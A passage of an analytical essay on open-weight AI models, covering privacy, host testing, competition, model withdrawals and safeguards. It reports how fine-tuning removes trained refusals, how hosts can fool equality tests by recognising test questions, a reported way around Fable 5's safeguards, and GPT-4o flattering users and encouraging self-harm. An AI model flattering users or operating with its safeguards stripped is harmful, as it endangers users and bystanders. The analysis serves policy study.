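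The gap may have changed since then, but the models have improved. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, while the score of the best open-weight model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the same index. The later model fits only after heavy compression, which may reduce its quality somewhat.

A small model is often enough for everyday questions. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), as reported by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, found that the best local model did at least as well as a frontier model on 71.3% of queries in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. Cloud models were still better at long chains of reasoning and the hardest technical subjects. The question about two medicines depends on facts rather than a long chain of reasoning, but small models generally store fewer facts, so I would want a local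 model to look the answer up.

### The skill needed

Solaiman and colleagues point out that someone who downloads bare weights needs technical knowledge to set up the right software and configure the model. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio have removed most of that work. Users must still choose a model size and degree of compression that suit their computer, which most people have never had to think about. But this is about as hard as setting up a home printer, so it gives sceptics only a weak argument.

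Changing a model is much harder. Anyone can write standing instructions for a local model, but most closed chatbots allow that too. Open weights also let users change the model itself. Retraining all of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3,250 GB of memory, according to Solaiman and colleagues. Methods that need less memory leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones. But the user must still collect good examples, run the training and check that the model hasn't become worse at other tasks.

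Some supporters of open weights rely on this difficulty. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written partly on behalf of GLM-5's developer, Z.AI, argues that the risk of malicious retraining at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. That is plausible, but the same barrier keeps out the person with the medicines. Supporters cannot easily argue both that frontier weights are too demanding for most criminals and that they put control in the hands of ordinary people.

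### What people gain by running a model themselves

Privacy is probably the most important benefit for users who manage to run a model on their own computer. A question about medicines can reveal an illness, and these users can ask it without sending it to anyone. This protects their privacy better than a company's promise to delete conversations, because the company never receives them. But a search query does leave the computer if the program looks for an answer on the web, and anyone else who can use the computer may be able to read the saved conversations.

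A local model also works without an internet connection. Tse and colleagues mention places with unreliable connections and cases where sensitive data must stay on particular premises.

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can keep the same version without the developer's permission. ChatGPT users depended on OpenAI's decision when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. So many objected that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. But a model that never changes goes out of date. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, so a person who still relied on it alone would get answers that didn't account for any drug warning issued since.

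Whoever runs the model can change its behaviour, for example by making it less preachy, training it to write in a language its developer neglected, or removing its safeguards. One person with a laptop usually can't make these changes, and the best-known example came from a company.

### The retraining of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American models at reasoning. R1 avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the status of Taiwan, or repeated the Chinese government's position on them. The following month the American AI search company Perplexity published a retrained version called R1 1776.

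According to Perplexity's announcement, human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. The company then built a classifier to find questions on these topics, collected about 40,000 of them in several languages, and trained R1 to answer them factually. It tested the result on more than 1,000 questions and reported that the censorship was gone and the model's reasoning was as good as before.

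Perplexity could make the change without DeepSeek's permission because R1 was open. If R1 had been closed, only DeepSeek could have made the change, and it had obvious reasons not to. People who used R1 1776 through Perplexity got franker answers without doing anything themselves.

But Perplexity made the change, not its users. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 336 GB at 4 bits, so hardly any users could have run it. Perplexity had the engineers, the hardware and a large supply of real questions, and it chose the topics. Its users exchanged one company's editorial decisions for another's. Most were probably glad to, but they had no more say in the new decisions than in the old ones. Perplexity also gained a strong model to offer without having paid to train it.

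Quantizing the model can also partly undo the change. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for subjects that a smaller version of R1 1776 would refuse to discuss. The censorship was gone at full precision, but some refusals came back in a quantized copy. Two services can therefore both truthfully say that they offer R1 1776, while a user may get a straight answer from one and an evasion from the other.

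### Checking what a host runs

That is a problem for most users of open-weight models, because they reach the models through a host. A host can compress a model so that it needs less hardware for each customer, or it could substitute a cheaper model. The customer may not notice either change, because the person asking about medicines still gets a fluent answer.

Published weights make it possible to catch this. A tester can download the original and compare its answers with the host's. Comparing single answers doesn't work, because language models choose their words partly at random and an honest host will rarely return the same text twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, solved this by comparing whole collections of answers:

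1. The tester runs the original weights on trusted hardware and collects several answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. The tester sends the same prompts to the host, with the same settings, and collects its answers.
3. A program scores the similarity of pairs of answers. A simple score counts the positions at which two answers have the same character.
4. The program calculates the difference between the collections: average similarity within the original's answers + average similarity within the host's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two. If both collections come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.
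5. To see how far from zero chance alone could push the result, the program shuffles the answers between the two collections many times and recalculates. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the host is probably running something else.

The test had a median success rate of 77.4% at detecting various deliberate alterations, using an average of only ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. If the test had a 5% false alarm rate, it would flag only one or two of 31 services running the published weights, so eleven is too many to be due to chance.

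The test detected a difference at eleven hosts but can't identify the cause, which could be compression, a different model or a mistake in the settings. The result doesn't show that these hosts were cheating or that their answers were worse. The test also misses some alterations, so some of the other twenty hosts may have altered the model too.

Newer comparisons suggest that differences between hosts can matter. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on the same mathematics competition at different hosts, and scores ranged from 36.7% to 93.3%. At least one of the weaker results was due to outdated software that ignored a requested setting, so a customer can get a worse model without anyone intending it. Later that year Moonshot began publishing comparisons of companies hosting Kimi K2, an earlier model, after finding that some handled requests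 to outside tools much less reliably than its own service did.

A host can cheat in ways that are hard to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based on text alone are unreliable when a host substitutes the model for only some requests, or recognises the test questions and uses the advertised model to answer them. The probabilities the model assigns to each word give much better evidence, but hosts don't have to reveal them. Comparing answers also can't show whether a host keeps users' conversations. To protect against that, users need a promise they can enforce or a technical guarantee.

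Even so, being able to check a hosted model against the original is a clear advantage of open weights. When a closed developer quietly swaps its model for a cheaper one, outsiders can notice that the answers have changed, but they have no original to compare them with. The check mainly helps companies that buy from hosts. A pharmacy chain can run it before signing a contract. Its customers can't easily run it through the chain's app, where a hidden system prompt and filters also shape the answers, and they may not know which model to compare. Moonshot's licence does require products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display "Kimi K3" prominently, but it waives this for companies that get the model through Moonshot or a host it has certified.

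### When users benefit through others

A defender of openness can accept nearly all of this and reply that users don't have to run or change a model themselves to benefit from its openness. Hardly anyone who owns an Android phone has read or changed the open-source Linux code inside it, yet they benefit from the work of people who did. On this view, open weights serve users because hospitals, charities, small companies and volunteers can build things that closed developers wouldn't, and because competition may lower prices.

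This reply is right about many cases. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep patients' records away from AI companies, and the patients need no technical skill. Tse and colleagues point to speakers of less common languages, whom a large developer may ignore because they bring in little money. A university or local company can adapt an open-weight model for them. If the sceptic means that openness is useless to people who can't run a model themselves, these examples refute the claim.

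But the benefit depends on whether the intermediary has the skill to do the work, has a reason to do it in the user's interest, and keeps doing it. When a closed developer fixes a fault, everyone who uses its service gets the fix, but Tse and colleagues observe that a fix to an open-weight model helps only if the companies using the model choose to adopt it. A pharmacy chain that set up its app two years ago and has not maintained it since may still be running a version of the model with a known fault.

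The intermediary's interests matter even more. Perplexity wanted to be known for frank answers, and its users wanted to get them. The hospital has legal and professional duties to its patients. The pharmacy chain wants its customers to get safe advice about medicines, but it also sells medicines. It could train its model to favour its own brand of painkiller, using the same freedom that let Perplexity remove the censorship. A chain using a closed model could try something similar with a system prompt, so openness doesn't create the conflict of interest. But openness does let the chain build the preference into the weights, and the licence doesn't require it to publish the altered version, so customers would see only the recommendation.

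## Competition and the ability to switch provider

A customer who distrusts the pharmacy chain's app can stop using it, and the broadest argument that openness helps ordinary people starts from this fact. If any company can offer a good open-weight model, every provider must treat its users well enough to keep them, which protects even people who have never heard of open weights. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* describes open weights as creating an "exit right".

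People who never switch provider can also benefit when others are able to, because a company usually can't tell which customers are about to leave. If enough shoppers compare milk prices, a supermarket has to lower its price for everyone. Similarly, a chatbot company that believes many subscribers would leave has to improve its price or service for all of them, even if few actually switch.

### Exit and voice

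In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two things customers can do when a product gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A company whose sales fall knows that something is wrong, but not what. Customers who complain can explain the problem, but the company may ignore them. Exit and voice often work best together, because a company takes complaints more seriously when the customers making them could leave.

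But customers who can easily leave may put less pressure on a provider to improve. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian state railway, which stayed bad despite strong competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service moved their goods by road instead of pressing for better trains, and the state covered the railway's losses.

Customers can credibly threaten to leave a provider only if the alternative is about as good, switching is easy, and they can take their data with them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reviews earlier research on the last two conditions, including an argument that people whose data is stuck on a platform have less bargaining power when its prices or service change. For a chatbot user, that data may be years of conversations, the facts the product has saved, and the accounts connected to it.

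A rough formula gives the most that a provider can charge above the price of an alternative before a well-informed customer should leave:

largest premium = value of the extra quality + cost of switching

A strong open-weight model makes a closed model's extra quality less valuable. It does much less to help users switch, because moving a chat history to an app built on an open model is no easier than moving it to a closed rival.

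### Prices and use

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied traffic on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, which came to just under 1% of the market for running language models. On average, open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones. They scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. The time they took to match a new closed model fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025.

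Nagle and Yue attribute the low prices mainly to competition between hosts. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Yet customers sent about 80% of their tokens to closed models, which accounted for about 96% of the revenue.

Nagle and Yue then looked for cases in which a customer used a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and scored better on the benchmarks. Moving all that work to the open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Extrapolating to the whole market, they estimated a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025.

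Use of open models has grown a lot since then. The investor Tunguz found that they accounted for 69.1% of tokens on OpenRouter by June 2026. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives similar figures for the company's own gateway, a service like OpenRouter. Vercel counts only four Chinese developers of open-weight models, so its figures may be slightly low.

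| Gateway and period | Source | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | Nagle and Yue | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter, June 2026 | Tunguz | 69% | not given |
| Vercel, April 2026 | Vercel | 11% | under 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% |

Spending has shifted much less than use. In July, Anthropic received 65% of spending through Vercel's gateway but processed 30% of the tokens. According to Vercel, companies decide what quality a task needs, then look for a low price among models of that quality. So customers can already credibly threaten to switch providers for routine work, but that is only starting to be true for the hardest work. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were the first open-weight models to win a meaningful share of that harder work.

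### What the price gap means

The price gap is good evidence that hosts compete with one another. It is much weaker evidence that closed developers overcharge, because a host pays only to run an open model, while the developer of a closed model must also recover the cost of training it. The gap also doesn't show that open models push closed prices down, since a sixfold gap that lasts for months suggests that many customers don't see the cheaper model as a substitute.

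Other research has looked for an effect on closed prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and found that they began falling faster in May 2024. DeepSeek released its open V2 model that month at $0.14 per million tokens, and OpenAI launched the closed GPT-4o mini soon afterwards at $0.15. OpenAI may have been responding to DeepSeek with GPT-4o mini, but it can hardly have planned the full GPT-4o as a response to V2, because it launched that model in the same month, at a sixth of GPT-4's original price.

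Du also found that prices halved about every 13 months for cheap models but followed no clear trend for flagships. Part of this contrast may come from the definitions. Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million tokens, so a flagship drops out of the group if its price falls to $5 or less.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that, for a given level of performance, closed models became cheaper slightly faster than open ones, and mid-range closed models had a sudden price drop that open models did not. Better technology should have made both kinds cheaper, so the drop suggests that closed developers were cutting their margins to compete. It doesn't show whether they were responding to competition from open models or from each other.

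Customers can also save money without any provider cutting its prices. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July 2026 because companies moved work to cheaper models. It would have stayed about the same if they had kept June's mix of models. Customers who stay with their old provider don't benefit from this kind of saving.

### Why customers stay with closed models

Technical difficulty can't explain much of the loyalty to closed models on these gateways. Changing the model takes one line of code on Vercel's, and OpenRouter exists to make switching easy. Frank Nagle gives Eastwood other reasons in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*. Companies build and refine whole systems around one model, and rebuilding them is expensive. Some also have reasonable worries about reliability, regulation or security, while others wrongly believe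 that using an open model makes their data public.

A simpler explanation is that closed models are better in ways that benchmarks miss. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the most impressive improvements in frontier models don't show up on public tests. If so, some of Nagle and Yue's $24.8 billion isn't waste, because customers were getting better models for the money. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations.

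*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. This probably understates how much customers care about price, because it compares different models and the expensive ones are often better. Still, the result is consistent with many buyers staying with their current model when a cheaper one is available.

All this evidence concerns companies and programmers who pay by the token. Nagle and Yue leave out chatbot subscriptions, so their study can't show whether open models lower what subscribers pay. The amounts at stake for one person are also tiny. Eastwood reports average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and 23 cents for open ones. If a question about two medicines and its answer total 1,000 tokens, they cost about a fifth of a cent with a closed model and about a fiftieth of a cent with an open one.

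A pharmacy chain that answers ten million such questions would pay $18,600 or $2,300, depending on the provider. The chain has a good reason to switch, and its customers may benefit if the saving lets it keep the app free. Heavy users could also save money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

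### When Fable 5 went offline

Besides price, users may want an alternative because a provider can withdraw a model, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using that model and the related but more tightly restricted Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

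Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived on 12 June without details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies had got Mythos back the week before. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, Fable 5 began handing some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8 after its return.

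The person with the medicines lost very little, because Opus 4.8, ChatGPT and Gemini all remained available. A company that depended on Fable 5's extra ability had more to lose, although few can have built much on a model that had been public for only three days. Vercel found that daily use of the model returned almost exactly to its old level in July, but that nine in ten of the teams using it were new to it. The earlier customers may have switched to other models, or most companies may just not have had time to try Fable 5 before the ban.

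If Fable 5's weights had been public, the government couldn't have recalled the copies. It might still have ordered American hosts to stop offering the model, but hosts elsewhere could have continued, and ordinary users abroad could have used the model through them without special hardware. This would have benefited the people the order was aimed at. But a government that feared foreign use this much might also have tried to block the release of the weights.

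Existing open-weight models would matter more if an order covered every leading American model, because users who lost Claude could not switch to ChatGPT. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models. Users could then still switch to an open-weight model from another country, if someone they could reach was hosting it.

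### When hosted models refused to help

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of open models, discovered that an attacker had used a swarm of AI agents to break into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff set out to use their own AI agents to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack log with frontier models from commercial providers. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The attacker's data, including the stolen passwords and keys, didn't have to leave Hugging Face's systems.

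Hugging Face's business is promoting open models, but its account is specific and plausible. This is also the clearest of these cases in which switching to a closed rival wasn't enough, because more than one provider's filters interfered. Hugging Face had the engineers, powerful machines and skill in judging results that an organisation needs to use an open model instead. It advised other defenders to choose and test a capable model before an attack.

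An ordinary user could hardly have run a model of this size, and someone with a hacked email account doesn't normally have a log of 17,000 events to analyze. But Hugging Face account holders benefited, because the company could find out sooner what the intruder had accessed.

Refusals affect individuals too. A chatbot may decline to say how much of a medicine is dangerous because it can't distinguish a worried parent from someone planning an overdose. Either of them could instead ask an app built on an open-weight model with looser filters. Hugging Face itself says its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

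Closed developers could also solve much of this problem by placing fewer restrictions on vetted investigators. In its list of models due for retirement, OpenAI includes a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 and tells users of that version to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. That wording suggests that some customers can get models that others can't. But investigators would still need the provider's approval, perhaps in the middle of an attack.

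### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. The people who protested were mostly ordinary users, and they wanted that particular model back. OpenAI responded by restoring it for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o".

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, ending a reprieve of about six months. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that people could adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of newer models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that 0.1% meant about 100,000 people. Campaigners objected that the percentage counted free users, who couldn't select the model.

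More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the ChatGPT model that OpenAI removed, according to Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*. Many had come to see the model as a friend or partner, while others had built their work around it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts about the model's earlier removal and found that roughly 13% described a practical dependence on it, such as for work.

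On 10 February, in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement demanded that OpenAI restore the model, apologise and publish its text-only weights. It threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions, or "global exit", if OpenAI refused. In Hirschman's terms, this was voice backed by a threat of exit. OpenAI went ahead anyway. When Quiroz-Gutierrez asked OpenAI for comment, a spokesperson pointed to its announcement, which doesn't mention releasing weights.

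The same tactic had worked in August, when OpenAI had just removed everyone's default model. By February most users had moved on, and the company could lose the rest without much harm. The researchers who objected to Fable 5's undisclosed limits won within a day, but they were customers whose opinion mattered a great deal to Anthropic. Users who are few and deeply attached to one product have much less power, because the company knows no rival can offer them what they want.

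Closed rivals could offer friendly chatbots, but only OpenAI could offer GPT-4o. If the weights had been public, another company could have hosted the model, and tens of thousands of devoted users would probably have been enough to attract one. Those users could then have kept using the model without any technical skill. Without the weights, some tried to build imitations by training other models on GPT-4o's answers.

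Even with the weights, users would have had to move their conversations and the memories ChatGPT had stored, and a host might have dropped the model once demand fell. They would also have needed the right version. Wu notes that OpenAI never published a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o through its programming interface, where the most recent dated version is from November 2024.

Keeping GPT-4o might also have been bad for some users. OpenAI withdrew one update to the model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and Small reports that several wrongful-death lawsuits name the model. A user's wish to keep a product is a good reason to take its loss seriously, but it doesn't prove that the product is safe for that user.

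Subscribers had 15 days' notice, while companies that use the remaining versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface had three months. They learned on 14 October 2026 that these versions would close on 14 January 2027. This is half the six months' notice that OpenAI's policy now promises for generally available models.

### Whether closed rivals are enough

Critics of the competition argument can point out that ordinary users can already switch providers. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can open Claude or Gemini in a minute, and none of the three depends on public weights. Du estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% in early 2026. DeepSeek took 13% of the market, so more than half of the share OpenAI lost went to other companies.

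For most people on most days, being able to switch between closed providers is enough. But these providers may all fail in the same way, as Hugging Face found with the providers' filters. Hirschman also warned that competing firms can swap dissatisfied customers, so that each loses some, gains others and sees no need to improve. Du finds that four companies hold 81% of the market.

Open weights make it much easier for a new company to enter the market, because it can host or adapt a strong model without paying to train one. The sixteen hosts of DeepSeek-V3 could compete for customers on price, speed, reliability and privacy. This gives users more variety than a few closed developers are likely to offer, even if those developers compete hard.

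### What switching can't do

Switching providers does not remedy harm that has already happened. If someone followed a chatbot's advice about their medicines and ended up in hospital, moving to a better chatbot would not cover the hospital bill or require the first company to explain what went wrong.

Where customers can see a problem, defenders of openness can rightly argue that competition prevents some harm before it happens, because companies that fear losing customers take more care. Customers quickly notice a higher price, a slow answer or an irritating refusal. But they usually can't tell that one app gives wrong advice about medicines slightly more often than another, so a company gains little by fixing this and may save money by testing less. Competition works much better for such hidden problems if somebody else measures safety and publishes the results.

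Open models could also draw away a company's most expert critics, because the people best able to judge a chatbot are also the best able to set up an open model of their own. If they all leave, the company keeps the customers least likely to notice a fault, a danger like the one Hirschman saw on the Nigerian railway. So far this seems a fairly small worry, because researchers who use open models still test closed ones and complain loudly about them.

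### Dependence on new releases

Open-weight alternatives also depend on developers, who can stop releasing them. Meta did more than any other American company to popularise open weights, but in 2026 it released a closed flagship model. It still releases the weights of smaller models such as Muse Glimmer, but those aren't a substitute for the most capable ones.

Developers seem to release models openly mainly for what they hope to gain later. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face to estimate the costs and benefits of openness to the companies that choose it, and finds that the short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs. A company that releases models for future gain may stop if its strategy changes or it runs short of money.

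A developer can use an open release to limit competition. Willison (2026) reproduces an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, which came to light in a lawsuit. Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, before Stability AI or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Users would have gained a free model but might have had fewer alternatives later.

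Defenders reply that no single company can end the supply. Tunguz describes how the lead among open models on OpenRouter passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, followed by launches from Xiaomi's MiMo, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent. That is a healthy number of competitors, but all are Chinese. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suspects that Chinese industrial policy supports some of this work. A change of policy in Beijing could therefore affect many of these developers at once. Artzi adds that if they copy closed models through their outputs, they also depend on the money that closed developers spend.

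Released weights remain available after their developer loses interest, an advantage no closed model can match. But they don't improve. If nobody released another open model, the three-month lag of early December 2026 would grow to about fifteen months a year later. A model that far behind might still answer a question about two medicines well if it can look things up, but it would be a poor choice for investigating an attack by the newest AI agents.

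## What happens to safeguards once weights are public

Released weights also stay available after someone finds a problem with them. Both sides accept the sceptic's fourth premise, that release ends the developer's control. For the person asking about medicines, it matters which protections disappear with that control and whether anyone else can provide them.

### Which safeguards survive

A developer of a closed model can keep protecting users after launch. The table lists the main ways to do this and what happens to each when the weights are public.

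| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer can strengthen them at any time | They come with the weights, but further training can remove them |
| Filters on questions and answers | The developer can run them on all traffic | Each host or deployer decides whether to run any |
| Monitoring | The developer can watch for misuse and faults across its service | Hosts can watch their own customers, but nobody can watch private copies |
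| Account suspension | The developer can shut a customer out | A host can too, but the customer can find another host or run a copy |
| Repair | The developer updates the service | The developer publishes a new version, and everyone with the old one decides whether to switch |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The developer can delete its own download page, but copies remain |

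The developer loses control, but hosts and deployers can replace much of it. A pharmacy chain that runs an open-weight model could filter the model's answers, watch for bad ones and switch to a better model if it finds any. Some developers supply the filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* mentions filters from Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia.

The paper also points out that anyone who has the weights can easily turn such filters off. This is a serious weakness against an attacker, but someone who wants a safe answer about two medicines has no reason to turn a filter off. Tse and colleagues therefore think removable filters are still useful for preventing accidental misuse. However, nobody has to install one, which is a problem for the chain's customers.

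Developers can build some protections into the weights themselves. The most durable is to remove dangerous material from the training data, because a model can't easily help with something it never learned. *Open Technical Problems* describes experiments in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons, and one method needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. But filtering did little when OpenAI tried it on its open-weight gpt-oss models, and a model with a search tool may look up the missing information. Filtering also suits specialised subjects much better than everyday ones, because a chatbot that had never learned about overdoses couldn't warn anyone about them.

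Developers can also try to train refusals that survive later changes to the model. So far this hasn't worked well. Inventors of such methods often report that the refusals withstand extensive further training, but other researchers have usually defeated them with much less training.

Few developers say much about these safety measures. *Open Technical Problems* checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing how dangerous the model could become if someone deliberately retrained it. None of the ten mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. The developers may have done more than they documented, but a pharmacy chain choosing between these models would have had little information about their safety.

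### How repairs reach users

If a closed model gives bad advice about a common painkiller, its developer can correct the service for everyone at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it reversed the GPT-4o update that flattered users, which outside testers had also found encouraging self-harm. *Open Technical Problems* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but the old one would have stayed on users' machines.

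However, the faulty update had reached ChatGPT's users the same way the correction did, and they had no say in either. A company running its own copy of an open-weight model gets neither until it decides to upgrade.

Repairing an open-weight model takes more steps, and different people are responsible for them:

1. The developer learns of the fault. It can't see how people use their copies, so it depends on its own tests and on outsiders' reports.
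2. The developer trains and publishes a corrected version.
3. Each host decides whether to offer the new version, and may keep the old one because customers have built products on it.
4. A deployer that fine-tuned the old version repeats the work on the new one and tests the result, because its own changes don't carry over automatically.
5. Anyone who built a further model on the deployer's version does the same.

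The repair can stall at any of these steps, and the developer often can't warn the people concerned because it doesn't know who they are. Researchers have methods for tracing a model to its parent, but *Open Technical Problems* estimates that mapping all the models on a platform like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and current methods struggle with models that combine several parents.

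A fix to a closed model can also fail to reach some users if the developer keeps old versions available to business customers. But the developer knows who uses those versions and can set a date for switching them off.

### Safeguards weakened by accident

A deployer may fine-tune a model for an innocent purpose and weaken its safeguards without noticing, leaving users with a fault that the original developer didn't introduce. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that this can happen even with ordinary, harmless training examples. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that standard tests often fail to detect the change.

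The pharmacy chain might train its model on thousands of friendly, concise answers about its products. When people describe certain symptoms, the new model may then be slightly more likely than the original to recommend a cough syrup instead of telling them to see a doctor urgently. Nobody at the chain intended this, and the staff won't find it if they only check whether the model answers product questions correctly.

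Closed models can have this problem too. Some closed developers let business customers fine-tune a model through the developer's own service, and several of the experiments that *Open Technical Problems* cites weakened closed models this way. The developer of a closed model can still check the altered version and keep its filters running, whereas with open weights only the deployer can check. Repeating the original safety tests after every change would catch many of these faults, and a chain that can afford to fine-tune a model can also afford the tests.

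### People who never chose the product

Bystanders are in a worse position than either group of users. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image, or whose medical records a hacker steals, can't protect themselves by switching to a better chatbot, because they weren't using one.

The clearest evidence of harm to bystanders comes from image generators. According to *Open Technical Problems*, modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. People have also circulated thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Most criminals don't need the skill to do this themselves because, as Tse and colleagues observe, ordinary users can download a model once a capable team has removed its safeguards and shared it.

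Closed systems also fail bystanders. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, xAI's closed chatbot on the social network X, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. xAI had all the controls in the table and could have prevented this, but it restricted the feature only in January, after a public outcry and pressure from regulators in several countries. A closed developer may not use its controls, but in this case there was one company to put pressure on, and its change applied to every user. Nobody could impose such a change on the image generators that people have already downloaded.

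### How much harm openness adds

It would be unfair to blame open weights for every harmful thing that someone does with them, since many of those people would otherwise have used something else. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow:

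marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are public − expected harm if they stay closed

An assessor estimates the risk added by open release by asking what the threat is, how serious it already was, how well existing defences work, what evidence there is that open models make it worse, how easily society could defend against the increase, and which assumptions the answer depends on. Kapoor and colleagues found that most research at the time was too incomplete to support an estimate. Tse and colleagues think this is still true of most evaluations.

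How much risk open weights add depends heavily on the type of harm. For scam emails, they probably add little. A closed chatbot will usually help write a polite message from a bank, because it can't verify whether the person asking works for one. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI in scams and fraud well documented, but say systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited.

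The marginal risk is much higher for fake sexual images. People could always alter photographs, but doing it convincingly took time and skill. Most large closed services try to block such requests, while someone running an open model can leave out the filters.

Biological weapons are the hardest case for open release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Publishing an equally capable model without effective safeguards would undo that precaution. Nobody knows how many attacks this would make possible, but a single successful one could be catastrophic, so even a small increase in the probability of an attack matters.

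Bad advice about medicines is different again, because it involves no misuse. The model would give the same advice whether or not its weights were public. Openness adds harm if deployers are slow to adopt fixes or accidentally weaken the model, and reduces harm if outsiders find the fault sooner.

In all these cases except the last, marginal risk depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. Publishing an equivalent open model adds little risk if criminals can easily get the same help from a closed chatbot, but a lot if the closed developer reliably stops them. Supporters of open weights have a good argument whenever closed safeguards are poor, and a developer that improves its safeguards makes its rivals' open releases look more dangerous by comparison.

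The measure can also mislead when applied to one release at a time. Once a dangerous model is public, a second, equally capable model adds almost no risk, and a third that is slightly more capable adds only a little. Tse and colleagues cite a warning from Bengio and colleagues that these small increases can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable on its own.

### The release of GLM-5.3

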